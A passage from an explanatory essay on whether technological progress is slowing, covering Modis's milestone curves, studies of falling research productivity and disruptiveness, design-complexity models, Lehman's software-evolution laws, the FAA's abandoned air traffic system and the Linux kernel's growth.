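Modis bases his physical argument for the bell shape on mixing cream into coffee. The cup is easy to describe at the start, when the cream sits on top, and at the end, when the mixture is uniform, but in between it is full of complicated swirls. He thinks complexity in human society will rise and fall in the same way. However, the cup is a closed system, and he accepts that the world his milestones describe is open. Sunlight keeps supplying the world with energy, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a peak at any particular time.

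### Why early data cannot show where the ceiling is

An exponential and a logistic curve can start out almost identical. If a logistic curve has reached a share *p* of its ceiling, the exponential curve it began by following is higher by

*p*/(1 − *p*)

| Share of the ceiling reached | How much higher the exponential is |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

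Anyone whose measurements may be wrong by 10% therefore cannot tell a logistic curve from an exponential one until growth is about a tenth of the way to its ceiling. Estimating the height of the ceiling is harder still. Suppose an exponential trend doubles every ten years and has just reached 1. A logistic curve that started on the same trend would now be at 0.95 if its ceiling were 20, and at 0.999 if its ceiling were 1,000. These two logistic curves differ by only 5% today, although one will end up fifty times as high as the other. In forty years the difference will be obvious, with the curves at about 9 and 16.

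Modis reports that when a curve is fitted only to the early part of a population's growth, its ceiling is uncertain by up to 75% in either direction, and even that range assumes the growth is logistic. By Modis's account, Kurzweil accepts that exponential trends eventually flatten, but expects this only after the Singularity. The two therefore disagree about the height of the ceiling, which is the hardest part of the curve to estimate from early data.

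Modis has the advantage of fitting the amount added at each step, which separates the curves sooner than the total does. At the midpoint, an exponential is growing four times as fast as the logistic curve that began with it. But very few of his milestones are close enough to the supposed midpoint to help. He says that both curves describe the 28-milestone data about equally well except for the last point, the 45 years between the transistor and the internet. The exponential curve would have made that gap about 29 years, judging by the ratio in his forecasts. The dates are averages over clusters of events, and the cluster for 1950 includes both the Second World War and Sputnik, so a difference of 16 years is weak evidence.

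Logistic forecasts sometimes succeed. Modis fitted a curve to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988, and it levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, which broadly agreed with data up to 1998. But he also thought that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, whereas Fisher and Severini put internet use at about 92% and still rising. Some ceiling was certain in that case, because a share of the population can't exceed 100%, but the curve still put it too low. Nobody knows of any such maximum for technology as a whole.

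### Counting AI as a milestone

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) identifies AI as a new milestone and ranks it with the internet. The paper considers only human history, in 14 milestones from the domestication of fire to AI. He dates AI to 2023, ten years before his forecast of 2033, and now expects the next milestone around 2050. He had earlier named AI as one candidate for 2033, so he can claim some credit for the forecast. But his earlier statement that nothing comparable had happened since the internet no longer holds.

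Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, fits the bell-shaped curve to the same 14 milestones. From the Renaissance onward, the gaps between the milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The gaps are no longer shrinking as steadily as before, which gives Modis some support, but they have not begun to lengthen, and the most recent is the shortest.

The fitted peak lies at position 13.71 in the sequence, between the internet (number 13) and AI (number 14). AI has no complexity value yet, because the value depends on when number 15 will come, which nobody knows. The whole decline therefore lies beyond the data. Modis used to place the peak in the 1990s, but position 13.71 corresponds to roughly 2015 if one divides the years between the internet and AI evenly. If growth were still accelerating, one would expect the peak to move later as new data arrived, although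 a single revision proves little.

The curve fits closely, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match). But the curve has three adjustable constants, and nearly all the variation comes from the last five values, since the first eight are all about 0.001 or less. Modis calls the method a heuristic and says it is an open question whether the acceleration will continue.

He also notes that world population growth peaked in 1997, about 25 years ahead of his complexity curve, and suggests that slower population growth leads to less innovation a generation later, though he does not present this as proof. If slower population growth were the cause, progress would be slowing because there were fewer new people, rather than because of a limit on how much complexity people can manage.

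Neither paper examines how AI changed during 2025 and 2026. If historians treat the AI of 2026 as a separate milestone, three years after the last, the 2023 milestone will have added about 0.33 units of complexity, nearly nine times the highest point on Modis's curve. If they treat everything since 2023 as one event, the curve could remain consistent with the record until 2050. The dates alone are not enough to decide which description is better.

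### Who picks the milestones, and in what units?

Modis's own lists seem to contradict his argument that people recognise the greatest milestones at once, as they did with the internet. In 2012 he described being told that Facebook was as important as the internet, and doubted that anyone would remember it in a thousand years. His fourteenth milestone now combines social media with AI and big data. If he had dated that milestone to 2010, when social media were already widespread, it would have come 15 years after the internet, close to the exponential curve's first forecast of 2009.

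The lists also overlap. Two of Kurzweil's fifteen come from Modis, who admits that one of the timelines in his original study consisted of his own guesses and that he added the dates to another. For his 2025 study, Modis used four main lists, including one he had compiled with a colleague and one that ChatGPT generated and he edited. He groups the events into periods that get longer at a constant rate going back in time, and uses these clusters to set the final dates. This makes it likely that the gaps will get longer going back, whatever the events are.

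Modis has considered the possibility that people forget old events. He replies that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period recent enough that people are unlikely to have forgotten anything of the greatest importance. This is a reasonable answer about forgetting, but it does not solve the problem of ranking recent events, which influence his forecasts most.

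Complexity also has no agreed unit, and Modis himself cites a count of 31 definitions. An agreed unit would help but would not make extrapolation safe. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) measured the complexity of organisms by the length of their functional, non-repeated DNA, and found that it had doubled about every 376 million years. Extending that trend back to a single pair of DNA letters puts the origin of life about 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. They conclude that life began elsewhere. Faster growth in complexity at first would also produce this result, but they consider and reject that possibility.

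### What might follow an inflection point

An inflection point is the point where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, thinks the long acceleration of history is approaching one, though he accepts that complexity is neither well defined nor well measured. His best precedent is world population. Its growth accelerated for over 10,000 years, until the rate peaked at about 2.2% a year in the 1960s, and population has risen more slowly since. This shows that a very old trend can break, but it can't be used to predict when the trend in technology will break.

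LePoire lists four possible outcomes: utopia, chaos, slower change and collapse. He uses imagined histories to explore whether a shortage of energy or society's difficulty in absorbing new technology would cause the turn. Without fossil fuels, wood would have become scarce and progress would probably have slowed before reaching today's level. With plentiful nuclear power, progress might have sped up for longer, unless society could not keep up.

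LePoire is fairly hopeful about slower change, because rapid change makes skills obsolete and leads companies to release products before testing them properly. He also expects engineers to keep hiding complexity. An electric car has fewer parts than a petrol car and needs less maintenance, but it depends on difficult research into batteries. This future resembles the one in which Vinge's programmers are relieved to have time to do things right, except that LePoire expects progress to continue.

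### Three balances between bottlenecks and innovations

Fisher and Severini describe the possible futures without choosing a curve. A bottleneck is a step that stays slow and limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become. New technology creates new bottlenecks, and people need further innovations to get past them. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, the result is what they call stagnation, where each advance takes more time and effort than the last. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If innovations grow faster, each makes the next one easier, and a Singularity follows.

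If the number of researchers is fixed, these three futures resemble the cases in the economists' growth equation where *φ* is below 1, equal to 1 and above 1. Fisher and Severini's "stagnation" therefore covers slowdowns as well as plateaus. They do not say how to measure either side of the balance, and they allow that history might alternate between the three futures.

Extrapolation can rule out a forecast once its date has passed, as it has for Adams's line to infinity and for the exponential curve that reached infinite change soon after 2022. It can also show a slowdown that is well under way, but it cannot locate a ceiling in advance. A curve of dates also doesn't measure effort, so if milestones became rarer, it would look the same whether ideas had become harder to find or fewer people were looking for them.

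## Is innovation getting harder, and is complexity the reason?

In most of the fields economists have examined, the same percentage improvement in technology takes several times as many researchers as it did around 1970. Economists disagree about whether this means new ideas have become harder to find. If they have, complexity is only one of several possible causes.

### The rising cost of steady progress

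The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. (Charles Jones's growth equation appeared earlier. Benjamin Jones, who studies the burden of knowledge, is a different economist.) Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the yearly improvement in a technology divided by the research effort behind it. They usually measure effort by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a university degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, even if some of it went to equipment.

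From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, or grew about 35% a year. Over the same period, the research effort of some forty chip makers and equipment suppliers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell by a factor of 8 if they counted only a narrow range of spending as chip research, and by a factor of 26 if they counted a broad one.

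They found declines in most other fields too:

| What improved | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Maize yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | rising |
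| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Cancer survival, per publication | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 |
| Heart disease deaths, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 |

In medicine, the measured decline in research productivity depends heavily on how effort is counted. For cancer, productivity hardly fell when effort was measured by publications, but it fell by about 5% a year when effort was measured by clinical trials. It also rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder.

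Bloom and colleagues measure progress across the whole economy by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while this growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. If one worker in a hundred did research today, the whole workforce would be doing it in less than ninety years. Long before then, research effort would have to grow more slowly, and the growth equation implies that progress would slow but not stop.

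Research productivity can fall rapidly even when a technology is not near its limit. Jones's figures for the growth equation imply that each doubling of chip density makes the next one only about 15% harder, far less than in the economy as a whole. But chip density doubled about 21 times in 43 years, which accounts for the 18-fold rise in the research needed to double it.

### Fewer new drugs per dollar

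Drug discovery is the most striking case. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, as Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* recounts. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over sixty years, that rate produces about a hundredfold fall, the figure Scannell gives in a later OECD essay. During the same decades, the individual steps of drug research became far cheaper. The cost of reading DNA, for example, fell even faster than the cost of computing.

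Drug research became less productive while its tools improved, so something else must have been holding it back. Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes in 2012: new drugs have to beat a growing catalogue of good, cheap old ones; regulators have become more cautious; companies spent too freely; and companies put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against a single target. Running out of easy drugs was not one of the four. Scannell has since concentrated on the laboratory and animal models used to predict how drugs will affect patients. These may be the main bottleneck, according to a National Academies profile, *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell*.

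The decline has since stopped. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, research productivity for new drugs fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, but by 2014 it had recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that output per dollar had stopped falling around 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024, compared with 18 in 2007. These counts don't measure how much the drugs help patients, and many recent ones treat rare diseases. Still, human biology did not get simpler after 2010, so its growing complexity as a subject can't have been the only cause of the earlier decline.

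### Is steady percentage growth a fair standard?

Suppose a hundred plant breeders add one bushel per acre to wheat yields every year. That bushel raises yields by 4% when they start at 25 bushels, but by only 2% when they start at 50. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, the breeders have become half as productive, although they add as much wheat as before. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that it might have been more accurate to title the paper as a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

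The objection matters most for chips, where each researcher was adding far more transistors in absolute terms in 2014 than in 1971. It matters much less for the other cases. Wheat yields have risen by roughly the same number of bushels each year, but research effort on improving wheat seed rose sixfold between 1969 and 2009, so each extra bushel took more research. For drugs and diseases, Bloom and colleagues already count drugs and years of life instead of percentages, and still find that research productivity falls.

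Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, found a similar pattern in science. They analysed the citations among 213 million publications and calculated how much structure these links add to the literature, which they treat as a measure of knowledge. The number of publications grew exponentially, but this measure grew by about the same amount each year. They also looked at 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the time from conjecture to proof. Their measure of knowledge is new and ignores the papers' content, and their sample of conjectures leaves out those still unproved. If they are right, each new paper adds less knowledge than earlier papers did, but total knowledge keeps growing at a steady pace.

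### Research that only replaces what is lost

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, accept that research effort has grown far faster than productivity, and calculate a 38-fold fall in the ratio for the US economy. But they deny that this shows a decline in what researchers achieve. Bloom and colleagues assume that research has immediate benefits that last forever. But a new crop variety takes years to develop and years more to spread, and it loses its value when pests adapt or a better variety replaces it. Economists who study farm research usually assume that its effects fade away within 35 to 50 years.

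Under that assumption, constant spending on research eventually yields no growth, as in the earlier equation in which a society loses a fixed share of its technology each year. Research then only replaces what is lost, and growth requires ever more spending, even if each dollar buys as much new knowledge as before. Alston and Pardey therefore reject the claim that ideas are harder to find, but their model comes closer to a plateau than Bloom and colleagues' does.

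Their evidence from wheat fits this account. Since 1970, about 200 scientists at a time have bred wheat in the United States. They and their companies introduced 20 to 30 new varieties a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. Varieties also go out of use sooner. The average variety in American fields, weighted by area, was 36 years old in 1919 and 9 years old in 2019. Yields, meanwhile, kept rising in a straight line. Breeders are not running out of new varieties, but many of these suit one locality or resist one new disease, and part of the breeders' work only keeps yields from falling. That part is upkeep in the sense of the complexity argument, although some of it is due to evolving pests rather than the complexity of the crop.

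### More patents per dollar

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, count patents instead, so they can examine separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They matched US patents to almost all private US employers from 1977 onwards. In their data too, research spending has tripled while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat.

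They find that neither the link between research and patents nor the link between patents and growth weakened. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% in the late 1970s and by about 4.8% in the mid-2010s. If a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster between 1977 and 1982, and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. From the 1990s on, however, the growth common to all firms, regardless of their own patenting, declined.

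Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms keep some inventions secret and patent offices change their standards. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with citations from other firms and with "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The results were mostly similar, though breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet, then dropped sharply before starting to recover. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might have become scarcer.

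Their findings also conflict with those of Bloom and colleagues less than the titles suggest. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 new ones to enlarge its stock by 10%, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100. Fort and colleagues find a link between percentages, so it can stay strong even as each new patent adds a smaller percentage to the stock. They say that more research predicts more patents but does not guarantee faster growth in the stock. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that laboratories have become worse at producing inventions, but weaker evidence against the claim that steady percentage growth takes more inventions than it used to.

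Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the extra output a firm gets from additional research roughly doubled. They attribute this to firms becoming better at inventing, which also makes their rivals' products obsolete sooner. A firm then has to keep inventing to hold its position, and much of its gain comes at its rivals' expense. This would explain why firms keep spending more on research while the economy as a whole gets little more growth from it.

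### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

A second dispute is about the kind of discoveries people make. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by how later authors cite them. If a discovery makes earlier work unnecessary, later authors should cite it without citing the work it was based on. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, *b* the number that cite both it and its references, and *c* the number that cite only its references. The score is

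(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*)

A paper's disruption score runs from −1, if it only adds to earlier work, to 1, if it replaces that work completely. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only its references, the score is 0.4. Park and colleagues found that the average score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and that patents showed a similar decline from 1980. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, and their share fell because the number of other works grew.

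The formula gives a score of 1 to any paper whose references are missing from the database, because nobody can be recorded as citing them and *b* and *c* are therefore zero. Holst and colleagues showed in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* (2024) that the data contained many such entries and that they were more common among older works. Most of the original documents did have references, but the database had missed them. A plotting error left these entries out of the published charts of the scores, although they were still included in the averages. Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to these entries.

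Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a decline remains when they leave out the faulty entries. In 2024, Macher, Rutzer and Weder found another error, this one in the patent data. The data left out citations to patents from before 1976, which made patents from the following years look more disruptive than they were. Correcting this makes the decline in patents' disruptiveness much smaller.

Even a real decline in the disruption score would be hard to interpret. Papers now list more references, which gives later papers more chances to cite one of them, and this lowers the score. Authors may cite more because they have more to know, as the burden of knowledge would predict, or because search engines make references easy to find. The score is therefore weak evidence that science is slowing, and weaker evidence that complexity is the cause.

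### Longer training, narrower experts, bigger teams

Benjamin Jones tested complexity more directly in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). If each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, inventors can study for longer or they can specialise. Specialists know less outside their own field, so they have to work in teams. He looked for all three changes among people with US patents, mostly from 1975 to 1999:

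- The age at which people received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade.
- The chance that an inventor's next patent was in a different field fell by about 6% per decade.
- The number of inventors per patent rose by about 17% per decade.

He also compared fields by how much knowledge lay behind their patents, counting the earlier patents each one cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields where this count was higher, inventors were more specialised and worked in bigger teams, but they did not start inventing later. His model predicts this pattern because people would avoid a field that demanded many more years of study for the same reward. Inventors in fields with more to learn therefore learn a narrower part of the subject instead of studying for longer.

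The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a further test. Mathematicians elsewhere suddenly gained access to decades of Soviet work, which was far ahead in some branches of mathematics but not in others. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis reported in 2016 that teams then grew faster in the branches where the Soviets had been ahead. Cheaper communication might explain why teams grow everywhere, but it doesn't easily explain why they grew faster where there was suddenly more to learn.

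Together these studies are good evidence that a growing stock of knowledge changes how people work, but they do not show that it causes most of the fall in research productivity. As Fort and colleagues point out, Jones does not connect inventors' age or team size to economic output in his data. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is too small to explain most of the fall. If his trends had held since the 1930s, teams would be about 3.5 times as large and inventors would start about five years later. Even if all of this counted as lost output, it would explain roughly a fourfold fall, compared with the 41-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues report. The calculation leaves out anything experts miss because they are more specialized, which nobody has measured.

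The rise in age is also slow compared with what a plateau would require. In Mesoudi's simulation, progress ends when learning takes up a whole lifetime. If learning time grows by 0.6 years per decade, it would take about five centuries to fill a thirty-year career. Age is rising slowly partly because inventors have specialised, so the growing amount to learn may increase the size of teams more than the age of inventors.

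Joseph Tainter is known for his theory that societies collapse when added complexity stops being worthwhile. In *Complexity and the productivity of innovation* (2010), Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter asked whether invention follows the same course. They found that US patents per inventor fell by more than a fifth between 1974 and 2005.

Their ratio of patents to inventors falls automatically when more people share each patent, unless those people also take part in more patents, so it largely repeats Jones's finding about teams. It can also fall while patents per research dollar rise, as Fort and colleagues found, because it counts only the people named on patents. If a laboratory starts naming five staff on each patent instead of three, patents per inventor may fall even though it invents as much as before.

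### How connections between parts slow improvement

Unlike these studies, *Role of design complexity in technology improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) uses a mathematical model of what happens inside a technology. In the model, a technology has many parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part also changes the cost of others that depend on it, as a bigger engine in a car might require stronger brakes. Let *d* be the number of parts that a change affects, including the changed part. Engineers try a random change and keep it only if the total cost of those *d* parts falls.

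Suppose first that every part is independent, so that *d* is 1, and that a new design is equally likely to have any cost between zero and some maximum. Once engineers have halved the cost of a part, only half as many of the possible designs are better than the current one, so an attempt is half as likely to succeed. If a change affects three parts, all three have to turn out cheap together. Halving their costs then makes success 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times less likely. In general, each further halving of the cost takes 2^*d* times as many attempts as the last:

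| Parts affected by each change (*d*) | Attempts for each further halving, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times |
| 3 | 8 times |
| 5 | 32 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times |

If some parts of a technology are more connected than others, the whole eventually improves only as fast as the part that improves slowest, a bottleneck that engineers cannot change without disturbing many other parts. A technology with few bottlenecks may stay the same for a long time and then suddenly get much better.

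In this model, a more complex technology improves more slowly but never stops improving. If the number of attempts grows by a fixed percentage each year, costs also fall by a fixed percentage each year, though that percentage is smaller when *d* is high. Progress also gets harder when *d* is 1, meaning the parts are not connected, so falling research productivity is not in itself a sign of complexity.

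The full formula shows why the two are so hard to tell apart. After *t* attempts, cost is proportional to

*t*^(−1/(*γd*))

where *γ* describes how rare good designs for a single part are (in the example above, it is 1). A technology whose good designs are rare and one whose parts are highly connected can have exactly the same improvement curve, because only the product of *γ* and *d* matters. To find out which is responsible, one has to examine the design itself.

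In 2017, Basnet and Magee counted words that suggest interactions between parts in the patents of 27 technologies, and compared the counts with how fast each technology had improved. Technologies with fewer such words tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56, so the counts account for about 30% of the differences in improvement rates. This supports interactions between parts as an explanation of why some technologies improve faster than others, but it does not show that technologies become more interconnected as they age, which the complexity argument also needs. Engineers can reduce *d* by dividing a system into modules that they can change separately.

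### Explanations other than complexity

If people make the easiest discoveries first, new fields should advance quickly and then slow down as they mature. The surge and fall in breakthrough patents around the personal computer and the internet fit this pattern. The burden of knowledge would produce the same pattern, since there is less to learn in a new field. But only the burden of knowledge predicts that researchers will need longer training. Later first patents, narrower expertise and the growth of teams after the Soviet collapse therefore point to a burden of knowledge, though they do not rule out that easy discoveries have run out as well.

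Research spending has risen, which weaker incentives would not explain, and Ando and colleagues find that this spending pays firms better than before. Incentives may still be weak in particular fields. For instance, a company that develops a slightly better drug has to compete with old drugs that cost almost nothing.

Regulation should matter most where governments have to approve new products. It is a plausible cause of falling research productivity in drugs, but productivity fell faster in chips, which need no comparable approval, so regulation cannot be the general cause. Comparing countries or periods with different rules for the same technology would help show whether regulation or complexity is to blame. If it is complexity, looser rules should make little difference.

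Research may also have become less productive because, as it expanded, it had to hire less talented people. Bloom and colleagues' measure allows for this to some extent, since less talented researchers should earn less and therefore count for less. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk blame a shortage of research capital, such as equipment. They estimate that researchers themselves became about 1% more productive each year in the United States from 1968 to 2019. Output per person can also fall just because the research community has grown, as it did in the model of researchers who copy each other.

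The last group of explanations concerns what happens after an invention. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* (2025) argues that markets no longer reward the most productive firms. It cites work by Decker and colleagues, who found that firms became more productive at the same rate as before but that the less productive ones gained market share, and by Akcigit and Ates, who found that firms at the back of an industry have stopped catching up with the leaders. If this is the problem, adding researchers will do little for growth. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws the same lesson for artificial intelligence as "an army of researchers". (Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works at this organisation.)

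Firms may fail to catch up with the leaders because the leaders keep them out with patents or lobbying, or because the leaders' technology has become too complex to copy. One could test this by looking at industries where the leaders' designs are public. If other firms still fall behind there, complexity is the more likely reason.

### Slower progress, or none?

Most of the things measured here are still improving. Chips gained transistors, crop yields grew, and life expectancy in the United States rose by about 1.8 years per decade from 1950 to the end of Bloom and colleagues' data. The number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend for a long time, but a steady flow of new drugs is still progress.

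Progress on a single measure does sometimes stop. Jet airliners fly at about the same speed as in the 1960s, and Bloom and colleagues name aircraft speed as something that may be especially hard to improve. Yet engineers did build a faster airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so faster flight uses much more fuel, and airlines preferred cheaper flights. Cost and physics explain the plateau in speed better than a limit on what engineers can build does.

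If complexity caused a plateau, a technology would stay the same for decades even though people wanted it to improve, paid for research and had not reached a physical limit. Nearly all the research would go into keeping the technology working. Crop research partly fits this description, because some of it only maintains existing yields, but yields still rise.

The data are also poorly suited to finding a plateau. For chips, Bloom and colleagues assume that density grew by 35% every year and measure only the change in effort. In their main sample of firms, they leave out any decade in which a firm failed to grow, on the grounds that shrinking is not a result of innovation, so a decade of research that produced no growth would be missing from their main figures. When they instead counted such firms as growing by 1% a year, average research productivity still fell sharply, but that method records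 a standstill as slow growth.

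## Can people keep control of software as it grows?

Vinge expected software to be the first technology to become too complex for people to manage, and other technology to stall as a result. So far, some very large software projects have failed, while others have kept growing and improving for decades. AI now writes much of the new code, which people tend to understand less well than code they write themselves.

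### Why large programs are hard to change

Changing one part of a program can break another part that depends on it. A program with *n* parts contains

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs of parts. That makes 45 pairs for 10 parts and 499,500 for 1,000 parts, so a hundred times as many parts means about 11,000 times as many pairs. This is an upper limit on how many pairs can interact, since programmers try to keep most parts independent. But anyone who changes one part still has to find out which of the other 999 it affects.

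Old decisions also restrict new ones. In the 1960s and 1970s, many programmers stored years as two digits because memory was expensive, and others wrote programs that relied on this format. In the late 1990s, organisations had to search huge amounts of old code for these dates before 2000 made them ambiguous. By then, many of the original programmers had left, taking their knowledge of the code with them.

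In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, distinguished two sources of difficulty in software. *Essential* complexity comes from the problem itself. A payroll program has to apply every tax rule, however well it is written. *Accidental* complexity comes from how programmers solve the problem, for example from using a clumsy programming language. Better tools mainly remove accidental complexity. If it accounts for a share *a* of all the work, removing all of it would make programmers 1/(1 − *a*) times as productive. A tenfold gain would require *a* to be 90%, and Brooks doubted that it was still that high.

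If Brooks was right, better programming languages cannot raise the complexity limit very far. His argument applies less to tools that help people analyse the problem itself, as AI can to some extent.

### Lehman's laws of software evolution

Meir Lehman studied the growth of OS/360 at IBM in 1969 and published three laws of software evolution in 1974. By 1996 he had extended them to eight, as Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) recount in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*. The laws apply to programs that serve some activity in the real world, whose requirements keep changing. (Programmers can finish a program that only has to meet a fixed specification.)

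Herraiz and colleagues list nine studies that tested the laws on open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. The table counts partial results as full ones, and it counts one study as both for and against the law of familiarity.

| Law | What it claims | Studies for | Studies against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | A program must keep changing or it becomes less useful | 9 | 0 |
| Increasing complexity | Changes make a program more complex unless people work to prevent this | 1 | 8 |
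| Self-regulation | Feedback regulates how a program evolves | 3 | 5 |
| Stable work rate | The organisation gets through work at a constant rate | 2 | 7 |
| Familiarity | People's need to stay familiar with a program limits its growth | 3 | 5 |
| Continuing growth | A program must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users | 9 | 0 |
| Declining quality | Quality seems to fall unless people adapt the program to its surroundings | 1 | 3 |
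| Feedback system | Feedback at many levels drives a program's evolution | 1 | 1 |

If all the laws held, large programs would grow more and more slowly. Wladyslaw Turski put this into a model in 1996. Developers do the same amount of work, *E*, on every release, but adding to a program gets harder with the square of its size, *S*, much as the number of pairs does. Each release then adds

Δ*S* = *E*/*S*²

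This is the economists' growth equation with *φ* = −2, so each doubling in size takes about eight times as many releases as the one before, but growth never stops.

Under the laws, growth could also level off if keeping a growing program in order takes up more and more of a constant amount of work. This depends on the law of stable work rate, which seven of the nine studies contradict, mainly because many programs grew faster and faster.

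In the largest of these studies, Stefan Koch found accelerating growth in about 40% of 8,621 projects, usually large ones with many participants. In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (2011), Neamtiu, Xie and Chen examined 705 releases of nine programs and could confirm only the laws of change and growth for all nine. In a 1988 study of the Unix operating system, Pirzada found that growth slowed in the commercial versions, as Lehman predicted, but not in the research and academic versions. That suggests commercial pressure contributed more to the slowdown than size did.

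These studies tend to miss failures. Neamtiu and colleagues chose actively maintained programs with at least five years of releases. A program that had become too complex to improve would probably not have qualified. Complexity is also hard to measure. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes 17 projects whose structure became less complex, 11 of which were growing at the time. But a program's average complexity can fall just because developers add many small, simple functions.

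*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a 2019 estimate that developers waste 23% of their time on technical debt, the extra work that earlier shortcuts cause. That is a heavy burden, but it leaves most of their time for other work. Neamtiu and colleagues cite broader estimates that put maintenance and evolution at 50% to 90% of the cost of software. These include every feature that developers add after the first release, so they don't show that upkeep has crowded out new work.

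### The air traffic system that the FAA abandoned

In the 1980s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out to replace its ageing air traffic control computers with the Advanced Automation System, which would include new hardware, software and controller workstations. IBM was the main contractor. In *Advanced Automation System*, Li (1994) of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending, told Congress that the system was expected to cost $5.9 billion, making it the largest purchase in a $36 billion modernisation programme.

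The software fell behind schedule early. Eight months after work began on the first main phase, the FAA and IBM expected a delay of at least 10 months, and they later raised that estimate to 13, according to GAO's 1990 report *Air Traffic Control*. By 1992 the estimated cost was double the 1983 figure, and GAO found that completion had slipped by six years. In the following year, delays totalled three years and costs rose by another $235 million, according to GAO (1993).

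In June 1994, the FAA scaled the workstations back to a simpler system, the Display System Replacement. The original project had cost more than $2.6 billion by then. GAO estimated that $1.5 billion of this was wasted because nobody could reuse the work, as CIO Insight's *Three Big Government IT Projects That Struggled* recounts.

In *Air Traffic Control* (1993), GAO mostly blamed management. It concluded that the FAA and IBM had agreed on an overly ambitious plan and seriously underestimated the technical challenges, and that the FAA had supervised IBM poorly. The FAA also kept changing its requirements and left some basic ones undecided.

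Complexity and management are hard to separate here, because managers are more likely to underestimate the work when a system is too complex for them to understand. The undecided requirements were part of the problem itself, so better programming would not have resolved them. In his USENIX slides, Vinge (2005) called such undertakings "Mongo Projects". They are usually very large, with customers who want them badly and cannot specify them, but are sure they will recognise success.

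Two decades after giving up its original plan, the FAA had much of what it had wanted, which is evidence against a complexity limit. It had tried to replace several key systems at once, but after 1994 it replaced them in stages. GAO noted that the scaled-back system still had unstable software in 1995, but by 2000 controllers had the new displays in all the centres that handle aircraft between airports. By 2015 those centres also had a new central computer system, about four years late.

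### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers and, as part of Android, on most phones. Godfrey and Tu found that the kernel grew from about 200,000 lines of code in 1994 to more than 2 million in 2000. It passed 40 million lines in January 2025. A new version comes out every nine or ten weeks, and about 2,000 developers now contribute to each one.

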